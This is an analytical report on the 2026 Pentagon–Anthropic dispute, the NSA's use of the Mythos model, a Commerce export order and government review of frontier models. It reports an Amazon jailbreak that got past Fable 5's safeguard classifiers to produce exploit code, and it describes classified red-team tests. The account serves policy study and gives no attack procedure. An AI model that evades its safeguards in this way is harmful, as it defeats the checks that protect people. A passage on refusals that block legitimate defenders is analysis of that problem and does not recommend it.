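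Davies gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, which then had to certify in writing that they had complied. Turner pointed out that contractors would struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. Four technology trade associations told the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that their members use Claude to write code and test their products, including for security certifications that the government requires. These companies often can't tell which lines of a program Claude helped to write. Some had found no adequate substitute for certain tasks, and in some cases replacing Claude would take at least six months of development and training.

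The associations supported Anthropic and named no companies, so the six-month figure may reflect only their hardest cases. But the Air Force laboratory's July letter left contractors who had not heard earlier 54 days to remove Claude. The associations also complained that officials were demanding compliance within days or weeks, although the Pentagon had given itself 180 days.

Contractors also had to guess how the dispute would end. Reuters reported that they were deciding whether to move quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way they could reverse. Keeping both options open costs more in the short term, but firms that did so would have been better prepared for either court ruling.

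Palantir had the most to rebuild, since its Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion. The company has not disclosed what the change cost. The dispute may have strengthened its position, because the Pentagon replaced the model but kept and expanded the platform.

### Anthropic's claimed losses and its results

Anthropic had good reason to fear a much worse outcome. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) that Hegseth's statement, taken literally, would have forced a supplier of chips vital to the company's survival to stop selling to it. The formal letter was narrower, and after it arrived Amodei wrote that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers.

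Anthropic still says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded damages. Anthropic's filings before its stock market listing show what it actually earned. The revenue and operating figures below come from Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The first-quarter operating loss is calculated from the half-year total.

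| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | Not given | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the ban. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Even at its ceiling, the Pentagon agreement would have brought in about 0.2% of the company's revenue for the nine months through September.

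Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and its costs jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The ban probably caused neither. Growth of 144% in a quarter is almost impossible to repeat, and Anthropic spent $14.4 billion more on computing in the nine months to the end of the third quarter than in the same period a year earlier. Its net loss of about $104 billion over those nine months came mostly from accounting changes in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

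Anthropic's claim may still be true. A company growing this fast could lose $2 billion in sales to nervous customers and still report record revenue, because its accounts don't show deals it failed to sign. But the results rule out the disaster that Hegseth's statement seemed designed to cause. By September the government was divided about the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios "we trust Anthropic", and Michael replied a day later that it was still a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. In November investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares at its listing, less than two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation.

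### Ways to lower the switching cost

The Pentagon's remedy for dependence on one supplier is to put several suppliers' models on one platform, which works only if staff regularly use the alternatives. If nobody uses a second model, its prompts will go out of date and staff won't learn its faults, so a command might need to send it a regular share of its daily work. The Pentagon would then have to test and approve every new version of two or three models instead of one.

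Several suppliers may insist on similar limits. OpenAI repeated in July that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The published contract language is looser, but a future government that wanted such uses might still gain less than it hoped by changing suppliers.

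Programmers can also make the model easier to swap by putting a common software layer between it and their tools. Each tool then sends every request in the same form, and an administrator chooses which model receives it. This removes much of the rewriting, but the map program in the earlier example would still fail if the new model answered in a different format. Programmers who want every model to work may also have to avoid features that only one model offers, and those features are often the reason for choosing it. The layer also creates a new dependence on its owner. If Palantir owns it, the Pentagon can change models easily but will find it much harder to leave Palantir.

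A copy of the model on government networks protects against a sudden cut-off. The best evidence is Claude, whose installed copies the military could keep using for months while it fought the developer in court. However, a copy becomes outdated, and the government can't easily update it without the developer's training methods, which the developer has strong reasons to keep secret. The government would also need a licence that outlasts the dispute and would have to protect the copy from theft.

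OpenAI says it keeps its model in the cloud and runs the safety filters itself. If the same is true on classified networks, the Pentagon could find it harder to keep that model running after a break with OpenAI than it did with Claude.

Continuity clauses would oblige a developer to keep supplying and supporting a model for a fixed period after a contract ends. They are easy to write, and Anthropic might well have accepted one, since Amodei said in early March that the two sides had been discussing a "smooth transition" in case they reached no agreement, according to Fortune (2026). A clause can keep the old model available but can't make a reluctant developer offer its next one on good terms. It would also have made little difference in 2026, because Anthropic never tried to withdraw Claude. The government set the deadline itself and could have allowed more time. Contractors would gain more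 from a clause of their own that guaranteed them time and payment to replace a model the government bans.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or limit its use after delivery if the licence is permissive. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which the Pentagon added to its classified suppliers in May, are open-weight. But open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, and several of the strongest are Chinese, which makes them an awkward choice for the US military. The Pentagon or a contractor would also have to host and update the model.

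A downloaded model also still reflects its developer's choices. EdgeRunner found that extra military training barely reduced an OpenAI model's refusals. An adversary can download the same parameters, search them for weaknesses on its own computers, and test attacks before using them on the Pentagon's copy.

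## The NSA's use of Mythos and its loss of access in June 2026

The Pentagon could move report summaries and strike planning from Claude to ChatGPT or Grok, but it had more trouble replacing Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos by April 2026, while the Pentagon was defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court. In June, parts of the NSA lost access because of an order from another federal department.

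### How the NSA got Mythos during the ban

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not sell it openly because it considered the model too good at attacking software. It limited access to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named. Most got access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was also using the model. One source said its use was spreading within the Pentagon.

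The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic left room for the NSA to use Mythos. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove the company's products, with exemptions for critical work. On 29 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that agencies, including the Pentagon, could still use Anthropic's models while the litigation continued. The NSA's red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, used Mythos through Glasswing, so the agency may not have needed a Pentagon contract at first, though nobody has published the terms.

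White House officials also wanted the model and were discussing access with Anthropic by mid-April. Amodei met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 17 April. Wiles personally approved the NSA's arrangement, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*.

The same report gives a practical reason for her decision. The intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips, Grace Blackwell, to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks. Punto Informatico's *Nuovi chip AI per la NSA e accordo con Anthropic?* adds that the White House asked Congress to approve $9 billion for new CIA and NSA chips, and that $800 million was already available for urgent purchases.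 If this account is right, signing a second developer would not have helped the NSA until it had the chips to run that developer's model.

The NSA was also negotiating its own contract with Anthropic. The draft barred the model from processing Americans' data, a restriction that, read literally, is stricter than the ban on *mass* surveillance that the Pentagon had rejected in February. It also reportedly left out the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth had made compulsory in January. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies. It is unclear whether the NSA and Anthropic signed it.

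### Michael's justification

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had to explain why the NSA, part of his department, was using Mythos when he called its developer, Anthropic, a supply chain risk. On CNBC on 1 May, he called Mythos a "national security moment" and said that the NSA and the Commerce Department evaluate all frontier models, including Chinese ones, according to *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* (Jain, 2026). MeriTalk reported that he told the Politico Security Summit the Pentagon would still not accept Anthropic as a vendor.

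Michael was distinguishing between studying a model and relying on its maker. The distinction is reasonable up to a point, since the NSA would want to examine a powerful Chinese model without installing it for its own staff. It also fits the agency's earliest known work with Mythos. The NSA tested the model on Microsoft's software and was impressed by how quickly it found vulnerabilities, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*.

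The distinction became harder to maintain as the work grew. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had about six engineers inside the NSA, guiding its staff and customising the model for particular uses. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarises the report, which the agency would neither confirm nor deny. The NSA would be very unlikely to let a Chinese developer's engineers into the building to adapt a model it was evaluating. Engineers working inside the agency would also have had a much better opportunity to tamper with a system than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, which it could not reach after delivery.

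*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August, gives the fullest account of the NSA's work with Mythos. Officials said the agency was using the model to test the military's own network defences and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the model. A senior official who had recently left the government said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

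Finding a flaw in a router can help its owner patch it or an attacker break in, so defensive and offensive research look much the same until someone acts on the result. Nobody has confirmed that the NSA used Mythos in a live attack. One person close to the arrangement told the Financial Times only that the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

### Warner's account of the classified test

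Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the best-known claim about the NSA and Mythos at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. He said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Rudd had told Warner this in a private briefing, and Warner was arguing for faster testing of models before release.

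The Economist quoted the remark, and people online cited it as proof that Mythos had hacked the NSA and that the agency had confirmed it. TechSpot more carefully described an authorised exercise that no agency had confirmed. But it still wrote that a model had "autonomously" compromised classified systems, though Warner had not said how much human testers helped.

Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, tried to correct the story on 21 June, saying that he had quoted Warner accurately but the line had lost its context. A US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

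Two days later an official gave a narrower account in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). In tests run with Anthropic through Glasswing, the model found certain vulnerabilities within hours but was not necessarily able to exploit them in that time. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it, reach the vulnerable computer and get past other defences. Reaching the computer is often the hardest part because classified networks are cut off from the internet, but testers working from the inside can skip that step.

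Both officials were anonymous and had reason to make the government's networks sound safer than Warner had made them sound. Warner was summarizing a private conversation in one sentence, and the NSA declined to comment. The three accounts agree only that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in sensitive systems when the government used it to search for them. None includes the number of systems or the seriousness of the flaws. The model was most likely Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5, only two days before Warner spoke.

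The government restricted Mythos the day after the hearing. The documented cause was a report about a different model, though many people assumed from the timing that Warner's remark explained the decision.

### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Only a few trusted Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

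Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in Amazon's discussions with the government before the government acted, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Spokesman-Review as *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and hosts its models, so it had much to lose from the consequences, though it also competes with Anthropic in AI.

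The severity of the jailbreak is disputed. The government said the jailbreak gave Fable 5 Mythos's abilities (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). David Sacks, who had recently left his post as President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of recklessness (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including some much weaker ones and a Chinese one, and all succeeded.

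Anthropic was testing its own defence, but outsiders supported it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed the research and found nothing to justify such a strong reaction. More than 100 security specialists and executives asked the government to withdraw the order. The government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic has the stronger case based on what is public.

The specialists' letter, however, casts some doubt on the NSA's claims of dependence. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", while Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. If the specialists were right, the NSA had more alternatives than its officials suggested, at least where it had the chips to run them.

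At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". The department did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to block sales of chip equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one this broadly.

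### Why a rule about foreigners reached the NSA

Under export law, a company makes a "deemed export" when it gives a foreign national access to technology inside the United States, for example by letting a French engineer use Mythos 5 in San Francisco. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that treating such access as an export stretches rules written for goods and technical data to cover a service that runs on American computers.

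The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. As Anthropic described it, the order did not stop American citizens from using them. The NSA's employees are American citizens, which raises the question of why Anthropic could not leave the agency connected.

Part of the reason may be that the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. If any of them helped run the service, Anthropic could have been in breach even when every user was American. Commerce's later letter easing the order specifically exempted these employees, which suggests that they had been an obstacle.

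The official who spoke to Joshi said instead that the NSA's red teams lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. By then Glasswing had grown to include members in more than 15 countries, and the order had cut off its newest model. The NSA had been relying, at least for this work, on a programme that Anthropic ran mainly for companies. An agency with its own contract and an installed copy would have been in a much stronger position.

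The timing suggests that Anthropic's general shutdown does not fully explain the NSA's loss of access. According to Defense One, some NSA analysts learned only on Friday 19 June, a week after the shutdown, that they would lose access. The NSA may have had a separate connection, or its lawyers may have needed a week to work out what the order meant for the agency. The public record does not show which explanation, if either, is correct.

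The loss may also have been partial. Another of Defense One's sources said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. That is plausible, because the order named only the two models released on 9 June, and some American members of Glasswing kept Mythos Preview. However, the official's statement to Joshi implied that the red teams had lost Mythos altogether. The analysts who lost Mythos 5 had probably had access to it for no more than ten days.

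The clearest effect of losing access was therefore that red teams stopped searching for weaknesses in the government's own networks. Nobody has reported whether the research on foreign networks also stopped, or whether an attacker got in because of the interruption.

In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable its model during an operation. Anthropic did later turn the model off, but to comply with a government order rather than to enforce its usage policy. His general worry still has some basis, because Anthropic cut off more users than the order required, within hours, and the NSA apparently could not prevent it. Any agency that uses a model hosted by its developer runs the same risk, whoever orders the shutdown.

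### When access returned

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic would no longer need a licence to supply the organisations on an attached list, or their foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Reddie writes that they included government agencies, but no outlet has reported whether the NSA was one of them.

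Commerce removed the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. From then on, export rules did not prevent the NSA from using either model. By mid-August, officials were telling the New York Times that the agency was using "versions" of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. If those versions included Mythos 5, the analysts who lost access on or soon after 19 June waited between about one and eight weeks to regain it.

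The August description also suggests that the planned contract had not yet replaced the arrangement, although officials may have been using "experimental" to keep the NSA's work apart from the ban. The Air Force also eased the ban that month, suspending its instruction that contractors remove Anthropic's products by 1 September. A Pentagon official called this temporary and said the department's order to purge the products was absolute.

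### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick negotiated the settlement with Tom Brown, an Anthropic executive, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks*. Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI, Commerce's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

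Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), listed three commitments. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail the same day, and its account matches the letter fairly closely.

| Undertaking in Lutnick's letter | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|
| Look for security risks in the models and deal with them | Investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, and let the government test the new safeguards |
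| Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give designated agencies early access to major new models and their safeguards before general release, with Anthropic staff to help, and work towards a voluntary standard for the industry |
| Tell the government about malicious activity | Report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share threat reports before publishing them, and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |

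Anthropic also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research with the government.

Anthropic's commitment on releases matters most because it covers models that did not yet exist. An executive order of 2 June had made government testing before release voluntary, for up to a month. Anthropic says its commitments partly continue nearly two years of such testing. But it accepted the terms while the government was keeping Anthropic's best products off the market, so they were not entirely voluntary.

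Neither Lutnick's letter as quoted nor Anthropic's post mentions a penalty for breaking the undertakings. The government hardly needed one, because Commerce could send another order as quickly as it sent the first. Anthropic asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers, with a transparent process for deciding when the government may intervene.

In 18 days, the Commerce Department had obtained a role in the release of Anthropic's future models, and the NSA would soon have a large part in that process. The Pentagon had spent months trying to get unrestricted use of Anthropic's existing models. None of the published commitments changed the two limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

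## The NSA's influence over unreleased models and cryptography research

The NSA relied on Anthropic for Mythos, but frontier developers were also becoming dependent on the agency. Under a June 2026 executive order, the NSA's director decides which new models the government should examine before the developers' partners get them. Later that year, the NSA reportedly asked leading developers to pause their codebreaking research. Hardly any of this rests on a law that requires the companies to comply.

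### How a model reaches the government before release

Government testing of unreleased models began as a civilian programme. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to submit new models to the Commerce Department body now called CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISI can test a model and advise its developer, but it cannot stop a release.

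Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the NSA a larger role. In the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Some of his officials feared that models like Mythos would help hackers, and others feared a licensing system. An early draft would have made testing mandatory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

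The final version is voluntary and allows 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a lawyers' summary, sets out how it should work:

1. A developer offers a model for evaluation.
2. Officials measure its hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, design the benchmark together.
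3. The NSA's director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
5. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the government helps to choose.
6. The developer decides when to release the model more widely.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order rules out mandatory licensing and gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. But a developer that takes part can lose up to a month to its rivals, and it shares the choice of its first customers with officials who have published no selection criteria. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies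 in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that worry realistic.

OpenAI asked for stricter rules than Trump was willing to impose. In a strategy paper published around the time of the order, it called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, with independent audits. The Decoder suspects a business motive, since compulsory reviews favour large companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the US market. That was probably one motive, but OpenAI's plan would also have put the tests in a civilian agency, under published law, where a company could see the rules and challenge a decision.

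### Models that the government slowed or limited

VandeHei said the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but he did not name them or give reasons. He added that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. Only a few cases are public.

In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI limited the first release but objected to the method, saying it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", Gold reported. That same month, an export control order forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so OpenAI had a recent example of what the government could do to a developer that displeased it.

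By September OpenAI was announcing a similar limit as its own decision. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company planned a broad release of its Astra model but would at first give only trusted testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities, saying that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in that area. OpenAI may have decided this alone, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company acted out of its own caution or agreed to a government request, which makes VandeHei's "several" very hard to check.

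| Step | What it rests on | Could the company lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI | Agreements the companies signed voluntarily | Yes |
| Early access for up to 30 days | Executive Order 14409, which instructs agencies and not companies | Yes |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A White House request | Yes |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A Commerce Department order, most likely under export law | No, though it could have sued |
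| Anthropic's promises of early access to later models | Commitments made to get that order lifted | Probably, but Commerce could issue another order |
| Pause in cryptography research | An NSA request, according to press reports | Yes, as far as is known |

A company can legally refuse a request, but the officials who make these requests also decide on contracts, export orders and supply chain designations. Emil Michael said in October that export controls could keep AI labs in line. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate, so their compliance is weak evidence of coercion. They don't want criminals to use their models or foreign spies to steal them, and they want to be able to tell the public that the government has examined the models.

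A company can challenge a formal order in court, as Anthropic did with Hegseth's designation, and the judge can then demand the evidence, but an informal request leaves a judge nothing to review. With informal requests, rival developers also can't tell whether they are getting the same treatment, and Congress can't tell whether a delay prevented a real danger.

### Clayton's task force

Intelligence director Jay Clayton has led the Super Intelligence Force since 4 October. Its name comes from a 29 September order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the force as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, and says it does not regulate anyone. Its members include Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs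 the government's personnel office. It answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role in managing them.

VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. This is his inference, but a reasonable one, because Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry.

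Clayton has to reconcile two aims. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), and Trump has instructed the force to keep the US ahead. But Trump's government was also trying to slow a line of research that American companies were leading. Days before the appointment, technology executives had signed a promise at the White House to police themselves. Trump called the promise "morally binding", but it left the force with no obvious legal power over them.

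### The discoveries and the warning of 2 December

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Someone who finds a shortcut to solving them can read or forge the data. A company can patch an ordinary software bug, but fixing a weakness in the mathematics requires moving every affected system to a different method, which can take years.

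Governments and companies had already begun moving to new encryption methods because future quantum computers may break much of today's encryption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's encryption standards, has published "post-quantum" methods to replace the vulnerable ones. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the change.

AI companies were also getting better at finding weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic openly published two results from Mythos Preview in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing data, and the other improved attacks on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

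Anthropic and OpenAI then separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people do use. Both were testing unreleased models at the time, and both kept the details secret. VandeHei dates their private talks with the government to the summer. He reported that the developers had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December, the NSA said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release the same day, the agency called them, along with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the change. The accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).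 Operators should isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

The difference in tone confused people. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Both messages can be right because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Data that must stay secret for ten years therefore needs better protection today, even if nobody can break the current encryption until 2030.

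Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the companies' account some outside support, saying that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The public cannot inspect the finding. It is also separate from the theoretical work on post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published two days before the warning, though many readers would have assumed that work was the cause.

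### Who paused, and when

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the request came some weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. As of 4 December, neither the companies nor the NSA had publicly confirmed or denied the report.

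In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a request or a pause. VandeHei's report followed a day later.

| Account | Companies the government approached | Timing | Result |
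|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, as Faisal relays it | OpenAI and Anthropic | A request some weeks before 3 December | Not reported |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | No request mentioned | Discoveries in "recent months", with prompt reports to the government | Restricted access and new safeguards, but no announced pause |
| VandeHei | "The labs", apparently including Google | Private talks since the summer; no date for the request | Unclear whether all of them paused |

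The dates fit together if the companies began reporting their progress in the summer and the NSA asked for a pause in the autumn. The accounts are harder to reconcile on what the companies did. In their statement, they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They would be unlikely to say that if they had stopped work altogether, although they might have paused briefly and resumed. The restricted access resembles the small team that the NSA reportedly wanted. My best guess is that the companies limited the research to fewer people, but no public document settles the question.

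The statement is also weak evidence of what the government asked for, because the companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them. The White House promoted the statement on X alongside one from Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential".

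### From requests to rules

After the joint statement, Reuters reported proposed rules on security clearances, a first look for the NSA and limits on commercial users. The rules were still proposals on 6 December, and their effect would depend on details not yet settled.

A clearance requirement could do the most to change how the companies work. The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, and frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. Clearances are also slow, as Anthropic has learned. If the rule covered only a small team handling dangerous findings, a developer could probably comply easily. If it covered everyone who trains a model capable of such findings, it could halt much of the company's work, because the same general mathematical ability helps with physics, software and cryptography.

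A requirement for early government access to unreleased models would replace the voluntary 30-day period in Trump's June order. The government could also restrict commercial access to other models, as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos. It would need legal authority for both. It cannot ordinarily classify research that a private company funds itself, and a ban on publishing would raise First Amendment problems. Export law is the most likely route, since the Commerce Department has already used it against two models, but no court has ruled on whether it authorizes such measures.

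### The case for a pause and the case against it

The risk of theft is the strongest reason to pause the research. An attack known only to an American laboratory harms nobody until someone steals or rediscovers it, and intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work. The companies guard it themselves, without the inspections that a weapons laboratory would face. A pause would leave no new research to leak, and it is quicker to arrange than better security.

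A pause would also give defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Most hospitals, banks and government offices are unlikely to move as quickly. If a pause delayed a practical attack by a year, many more of them would be safe when the attack came. But a pause would not protect data that an adversary had already copied, since the old encryption on those copies cannot be replaced.

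The main harm is lost defensive work. Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so they attack methods to protect people. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is still choosing its new methods. For example, Mythos Preview weakened HAWK when HAWK was only a candidate and easy to abandon. The same discovery ten years later, with HAWK in millions of devices, might have been a disaster.

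The safeguards companies are adding could do similar harm. A model that refuses to help with new attacks will also refuse to help a university cryptographer test a proposed standard, unless the developer arranges an exception. Models already refuse to help legitimate network defenders who use words like "exploit". Attackers with a capable open-weight model would not face these refusals.

The other objection is that the NSA can ask American developers to stop but has no such influence over Chinese ones. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third could. A long pause might then leave the US unaware of a weakness that an adversary was using. The risk depends on the gap between American and Chinese models, and it is much smaller for a pause of a few months than for one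 that lasts until every hospital has changed its systems.

The case for a pause is strong for research that turns a known weakness into a practical attack on methods still in use, because defenders learn little more from the finished attack than from the weakness itself. But it is weak for research that tests the new standards, because any flaw needs to come to light before everyone has switched to them. The press accounts describe a request to stop cryptography research in general, which would include both kinds.

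Secrecy also causes problems. The rumours about Anthropic spread when nobody could say what the companies had found, and a week of warnings unsettled the markets for cryptocurrencies, which rely on the same kinds of mathematics.

### An agency that breaks codes and protects them

The NSA's jobs of protecting information and breaking codes conflict when someone reports to it that a cryptographic method is broken. The weakness may worry its defenders but could be valuable to its code-breakers, who can keep exploiting it only while others still trust the method. The same conflict arises when the agency gets a new model up to 30 days before the trusted partners do, because it could use that time to find flaws for defenders to fix or for its own spies to exploit.

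Export controls on encryption are one reason cryptographers are wary. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of strong encryption, and until 1996 it treated such software much like a weapon. American companies sold weakened versions abroad, while foreign firms offered strong ones. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened versions, which put their visitors at risk. This history is a warning about safety rules that outlive their purpose, but it applies less closely to the 2026 request, because the mathematics behind strong encryption was already public in the 1990s, and a few companies can keep an unpublished result quiet for longer.

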